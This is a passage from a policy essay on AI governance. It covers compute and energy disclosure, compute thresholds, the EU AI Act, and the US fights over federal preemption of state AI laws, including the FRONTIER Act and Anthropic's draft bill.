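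|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 80 million | Type of chip and share of its speed achieved |
| Electricity | 100 gigawatt-hours | Power draw of the servers and cooling |
| Carbon dioxide | 5,000 or 60,000 tonnes | Location of the data centre |
| Water | No estimate possible | Cooling system, climate and type of power station |
| Energy after training | No estimate possible | Number of requests and energy per request |

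The reported compute figure is a starting point for estimating emissions, but every step of the calculation needs other information. The missing location matters most, since moving the training from France to Poland would increase the estimate twelvefold. Chip speed makes a twofold difference. If the chips had achieved 25% or 50% of their top speed instead of 35%, training would have taken 112 million or 56 million chip-hours.

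Companies can also count carbon in different ways. Meta reported 8,930 tonnes for training Llama 3.1 405B based on where the training took place, and zero under a "market-based" method that credits it for buying renewable energy.

The last row of the table may matter most. In June 2025 Sam Altman said an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. If people sent a model a billion such queries a day, it would use 340 megawatt-hours daily and take about ten months to pass the 100 gigawatt-hours used for training. Agents that work for hours on one task would reach that total much sooner.

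### Who has used the figures

A rule requiring disclosure of both compute and energy use could serve both communities, but it serves neither until somebody uses the information. The AI Office may be using it privately, but the best public example of such use relies on voluntary disclosure.

Meta published the number of training operations, chip-hours, power rating and emissions for Llama 3.1 405B. People worried about dangerous capabilities could see that the model was well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and those worried about the climate could see roughly how much the training had emitted. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual data report on the field, listed Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes alongside estimates of 588 tonnes for GPT-3 and 5,184 for GPT-4. Readers can check Meta's figure against its chip-hours, but OpenAI has not published the details needed to do the same for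 GPT-4.

In 2019, without such details, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from a Google project that searched automatically for a better language model design. Their estimate was 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues cited it in the Stochastic Parrots paper. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google, including Jeff Dean, whose account of her departure Gebru disputed, reported that the estimate was 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed that the search ran on ordinary hardware in an average American data centre and used full-sized models, when it used much smaller ones.

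Google was probably right about the number, since it had the records, but outsiders made the mistake because Google had not published enough information. A critic who has to guess may exaggerate, and the company can then discredit them with figures it could have released at the start.

Safety researchers have used compute figures mostly to make forecasts and draw up proposals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 will have passed 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. To enforce any of these limits, inspectors would have to find large groups of chips and learn what they were being used for. They could also record electricity and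 water use, but the comparison of thresholds covers only computing.

### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a different level of ability each year.

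Hooker also argued, as the ethics community could have, that because no deployed model had reached the American threshold, the order's reporting rule addressed dangers that future models might pose and ignored the harm that existing ones were doing. Hooker was right about the threshold, although other parts of the order dealt with present harms. Cohere had an interest in the question because it sold smaller models, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

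Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers a question. With an hour of computing, a model may solve a problem it could not solve in a second, but its training compute is the same either way.

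The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the last method, using more computing per answer, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It can give a model below the threshold the abilities of one above it, though Ord notes that a model as capable as GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times more computing per answer. He sees no easy way to fix the threshold, because one that included this computing would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer cannot know when it finishes training.

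Thresholds can catch too many models as well as too few. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

Critics also worry about the effect on competition. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 operations, saying it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The objection is reasonable if the duties are expensive, but much weaker if developers only have to report a number, because a company that can pay for 10^25 operations can afford to report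 how many it used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, which favours regulating AI through compute, warns that some versions would centralise control over an important technology. Ethics researchers who want to expose market power would not want a reporting rule that became a licence only a few companies could get.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold only has to decide which models deserve a closer look. That is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, but it depends on the threshold catching those models. The latest evidence on whether it does comes from Anthropic.

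### Most 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports his explanation that better algorithms have made compute an insufficient guide to capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on a test of their first stage of training, but 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

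This is a serious problem for the safety community's use of the figure. If Biden's order had still been in force, its main threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models, and the proposed international limits of 10^27 would not have covered them either. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train something dangerous. backslashN also says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving out a stage of training.

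Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26. If they did, that threshold would still catch the models that matter most, at least for now. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of the Claude range, but Kaplan wrote that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10^26 and didn't say how much less.

Energy researchers have a different reason to revise their work. If public estimates of Claude's training compute were too high, the emissions estimates based on them probably were too. But a smaller training run is weak evidence that Anthropic's total footprint is small. Josh You's data note for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed rent of $2 per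 chip-hour, the 80 million chip-hours in the worked example cost $160 million, so one quarter's spending would pay for about sixty such runs. Most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

The same comparison matters to the argument about market power. The quarterly spending shows that competing at the top takes much more money than a $160 million training run. Someone who saw only the cost of the run might think the market was fairly open, because many companies could afford it, even though a university could not.

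Both communities therefore now have reason to ask for the compute that companies use after training, but *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold rule attaches a duty to it. A safety researcher wants to know how much computing a model can usefully spend on one hard task, while an energy researcher wants the total across all customers and where the computing happens. The documentation form under the EU's voluntary code comes closest to meeting both needs, since it covers the energy used in training and a benchmark of the computing needed to run the model. However, the form goes to officials, and the benchmark can't be turned into a total without knowing the number of requests. Heim and Koessler suggest studying how to combine training compute with the number of users. That would help, because an ethics researcher would also want to know how many people a hiring tool affects.

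In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute, so that the public can follow how quickly AI is improving and how much of the research AI does. These are the safety side's concerns. If Anthropic added the total electricity used and the location of the data centres, the publication would also be useful to people who study energy and water, and Anthropic would not have to reveal how it trains its models.

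## When have the two sides backed the same laws?

The first draft of the EU's AI Act barely covered general-purpose AI models. Critics from both communities argued for covering them, though separately and for partly different reasons. The Act now covers them, so developers have to document their models' compute and energy use. In the United States, groups from both sides have signed the same letters against federal bills that would override state AI laws.

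### The EU's AI Act in 2023

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems mostly by what people would use them for. Software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk, while a spam filter did not. A language model such as GPT-3 has no single use, so most duties would have fallen on whichever company built a hiring tool with it. In December 2022 the EU's governments agreed to give developers of general-purpose systems some duties, but exempted any developer whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses.

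In April 2023, two weeks after Gebru and colleagues rejected the pause letter, the AI Now Institute published a brief calling for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR helped write it, as did a researcher from the Mozilla Foundation. They argued that these models had already done harm and that companies building on them could not remove it. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, did not choose the training data for the model it rents and usually cannot see that data. They therefore wanted developers' duties to start when they collect the data, and said a disclaimer should not cancel those duties. They also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a formality.

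The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the law to cover these models. Like AI Now, it argued that a fault in one model would spread to every product built on it, and that the developer was better placed to fix it than a small firm further down the supply chain. But it also expected the models to become much more powerful, and wanted the law to apply to their developers before that happened.

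Both sides got much of what they wanted. The final Act requires nearly all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are close to AI Now's demands. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety community had asked for most of these additional duties.

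AI Now lost part of the argument about disclaimers. A developer that clearly states its AI system must not be turned into a high-risk one does not have to give documentation to a company that turns it into one anyway.

Neither campaign can take much credit for the outcome, because ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and politicians could hardly have passed an AI law that ignored it. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT with codes of conduct, so pressure to keep the rules probably mattered. The two communities could also ally easily, because legislators could add the duties one side wanted without removing those the other wanted.

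### The 99 to 1 vote

American campaigners on the two sides have cooperated mostly to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, which is called preemption. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written their own, and AI companies and their allies have asked for a federal law that would override them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, as proposed by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she feared that the provision would override it.

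That autumn, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. More than 250 organisations objected in a letter from the left-wing campaign group Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signatories included AI Now, DAIR, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and unions representing actors, teachers and service workers. At least two groups from the safety community also signed: Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and The Alliance for Secure AI, which warns the public about the dangers of advanced AI.

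Most of the letter was about present harms, including biased health decisions, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. But it also warned that, without state safeguards, people could abuse AI to attack essential services or make biological weapons. A union worried about automated sackings and a group worried about pandemics could both support that sentence without agreeing on which danger was worse. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", in 2021.

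Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. A few days later, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his officials considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law. He told them to spare state laws on child safety but did not ask the same for laws against discrimination. He complained in the order that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

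### Which groups signed?

Other safety groups joined a smaller letter to the Senate in February 2026, for the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation and often sides with the safety community, and 29 other groups argued that preemption would give AI companies similar protection (ARI, 2026). In June, more than 130 organisations signed a third letter, which Demand Progress organised to oppose a new House draft.

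| Organisation | November 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance for Secure AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Encode AI | Signed | Signed | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Signed | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No | Signed | No |
| AI Now Institute | Signed | No | Signed |
| Data & Society | Signed | No | Signed |
| DAIR | Signed | No | No |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Signed | No | No |
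| Service Employees International Union | Signed | No | Signed |
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Common Cause | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The two sides have worked together, but unevenly. Only one of the four safety groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, signed all three letters, and the two big coalitions consisted mostly of unions, civil rights groups, consumer groups and parents. The Future of Life Institute and ARI signed only the February letter, alongside child-safety groups, Public Citizen and Common Cause, but no unions.

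ARI's missing signature is only weak evidence that it supported the House draft, because outsiders don't know which groups the organisers asked to sign. The June signatories also cited an ARI article as a source.

Four organisations known largely for worrying about advanced AI signed the February letter, whose specific examples were all present harms, namely workplace surveillance, deepfakes and harm to children and consumers. The signatories mentioned "emerging risks" but not extinction, weapons or loss of control.

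### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people deploy AI.

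In return, the largest developers would have faced federal rules on transparency and outside auditing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that these rules borrowed heavily from state laws on frontier models. Auditors would have examined cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control.

Supporters of preemption say one national rule is better than many. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, praised a later version for its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the June draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers" because state attorneys general could have helped enforce it. Obernolte also argued that the law would keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,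 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The case for one national rule is fairly good for frontier models, because a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train another for Illinois. The case is weaker for hiring tools, since employers already follow different employment laws in different states.

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) replied that the few state laws regulating AI were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". Its signatories also objected to the distinction between development and deployment. They argued that if a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to build a bioweapon, the company can comply only by changing how it trains the model. They said the same of a ban on algorithms that refuse loans because of race, so a company could call almost any rule about AI's behaviour a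 rule about development.

"Almost any" goes too far. A state could still make an employer audit its hiring tool, as New York City does, or punish a bank that discriminates. But it might not be able to make the underlying model's developer test it with pairs of CVs before release. Nearly all the rules that safety researchers want would apply at that earlier stage, so a ban on regulating development threatened their agenda more directly than the ethics community's.

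The signatories also argued that preemption works even if companies lose in court. A state attorney general with a small budget may decide not to bring a case if a rich company will spend years arguing that federal law blocks it.

The draft had critics across the alliance. Two of them spoke to the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep leading. Progressives in Trahan's home state also objected, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

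The sponsors rewrote the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers. State laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection would stay. The change won over Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had signed the November letter and opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases.

Some people on the safety side also came to support the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". ARI was less satisfied, complaining in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

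### What California and New York require

The state laws most exposed to the FRONTIER Act are the ones the safety community worked hardest to pass. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who warn about such dangers.

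New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, adds mandatory outside audits.

SB 53 is a small example of cooperation. Its official sponsors were two AI safety groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power and later signed the June 2026 letter. The law protects whistleblowers and plans a public computing cluster for researchers who cannot afford their own, which both communities have reason to want. It does nothing about a hiring tool that rejects women, so someone worried about discrimination could support SB 53 without getting any direct help from it.

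That makes the state laws an awkward subject for the alliance. A federal law that overrides SB 53 along with laws on civil rights and child safety would give both communities something to defend, but civil rights groups would have much less reason to spend money and time opposing one that overrides only frontier-model laws such as SB 53. Public Knowledge's change of mind in July suggests how quickly some groups might leave the alliance.

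### Which protections would each side trade?

Anthropic has both opposed and supported federal preemption of state AI rules. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state rules unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. By the autumn, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft of such a law, which Politico published on 16 October.

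The draft would override state laws on frontier developers' public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil rights laws alone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The federal government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

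Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger. A company could pay its evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates were furious, and Nathan Calvin of Encode called himself "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that evaluators would need no licence, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. States also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks that would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

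Under the draft, which was written by a company that safety researchers founded, the safety community would give up the most. It would lose the state laws it had won and get a federal system that many of its members consider weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Organisations that work on discrimination or child safety would gain nothing new, but they would keep their main laws.

Under the June draft, by contrast, safety groups would have gained federal audits for loss of control and weapons but lost state action on AI development. Civil rights groups would have risked losing some state protections and gained no new protection from discrimination. A safety group that expects a catastrophe within a few years might reasonably think strong federal audits were worth the loss, but some of the protections at risk would be other people's. Silva and Oduro's complaint about whose harm counts applies well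 to such a bargain.

No safety group on the three letters has publicly offered that trade, but some appear willing to accept a narrower one. Purser praised the FRONTIER Act even though it would override SB 53. Purser's main objection to Anthropic's draft was that it lacked a federal system "that can evolve in time". Groups on the ethics side have been more willing to accept preemption once it no longer affected their own laws.

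The dividing line may also be less clear than either bill suggests. New York City's hiring law requires an independent evaluation for discrimination and a public summary. At least for a tool that runs on a frontier model, whether a court would call that a civil rights law or a law on outside evaluation would depend on the exact wording. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured, because Anthropic had been willing to circulate these terms as its opening request.

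### Where preemption stands

Since 2025 most proposals have covered fewer state laws than the original ten-year ban.

| Date | Proposal | State rules it would override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Autumn 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | State AI laws broadly | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Regulation of AI development, for three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
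| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Rules on catastrophic risk | Not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws, extent unclear | Text not published in September |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Disclosure, evaluation and incident rules for frontier AI | Anthropic promised changes |

The Senate draft comes from Republican majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe ones, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

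By the end of November Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January, when unpassed bills lapse and must be reintroduced. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to respond coolly to whatever the Democrats propose. Trump can veto a bill, so new federal protections would probably need Republican votes.

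### Should the safety community join a wider movement?

Safety advocates have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to campaign on jobs, children and data centres as well as extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they should and reports the objections. "Normies" here are ordinary people who do not follow AI closely. Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco that March, had drawn a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and mostly men.

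Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will act on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that the organised groups who turn up will decide what it does. He thinks hundreds of people will protest over jobs, surveillance and data centres, but not over extinction. He sees all three issues as symptoms of a few billionaires and executives gathering power without limits. Safety advocates who fear gradual disempowerment are describing much the same problem in different words.

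John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". His example is an Ohio family. The father dislikes the AI rules at work, someone is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT and the eldest child is thinking of leaving university for a building job. Sherman wants advocates to take up all of these worries.

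Sherman has also shown how a popular campaign can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. After this year's attack on Sam Altman's house, safety organisations have good reason to be careful about such language.

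Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a popular movement for a different reason. He fears that a movement trying to satisfy everyone will drop extinction risk first, because demands such as a halt to data centres or new child-safety rules will always attract more people. He also thinks these demands often make poor policy. In his view, the safety community's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could damage both.

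Polls support part of each argument. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, a research group, existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. In an NBC News poll, AI had a lower net favorability among voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A movement would have a lot of discontent to draw on, but very little of it is about extinction.

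Someone who ranks extinction low may still think it possible but worry more about next month's rent. As McCoy says, people's focus on present problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. But the ranking does suggest that preventing extinction would be the easiest demand for a coalition to give up when it has to compromise, as Leicht fears.

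The preemption fight offers some evidence on whether that has happened. The February letter fits Leicht's prediction, since safety groups signed a text that left out their main concern. So does Cruz's decision to cancel a committee session on catastrophic-risk legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, though by September he was talking about holding another one. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft all centre on catastrophic risk, so joining broad campaigns against preemption has not pushed it out of the main federal bills.

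McCoy can point out that in 2025 a few safety organisations could not have produced a 99 to 1 vote or kept preemption out of the defence bill on their own. Both results depended on parents, musicians, unions, state officials and Republicans who distrust technology companies. Leicht can answer that these groups were all blocking a bill, which is easier than agreeing on one, and that specialists wrote the provisions on audits and loss of control.

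Both answers are reasonable, and they can be combined. Specialists can draft a bill and a broad coalition can bring it votes, provided the bill includes something the coalition's members want. Current bills mostly offer them a promise to leave their state laws alone. A bill that required outside audits for both discrimination and loss of control would give unions and civil rights groups a reason to campaign for it, though it would give companies and Republicans more reasons to oppose it.
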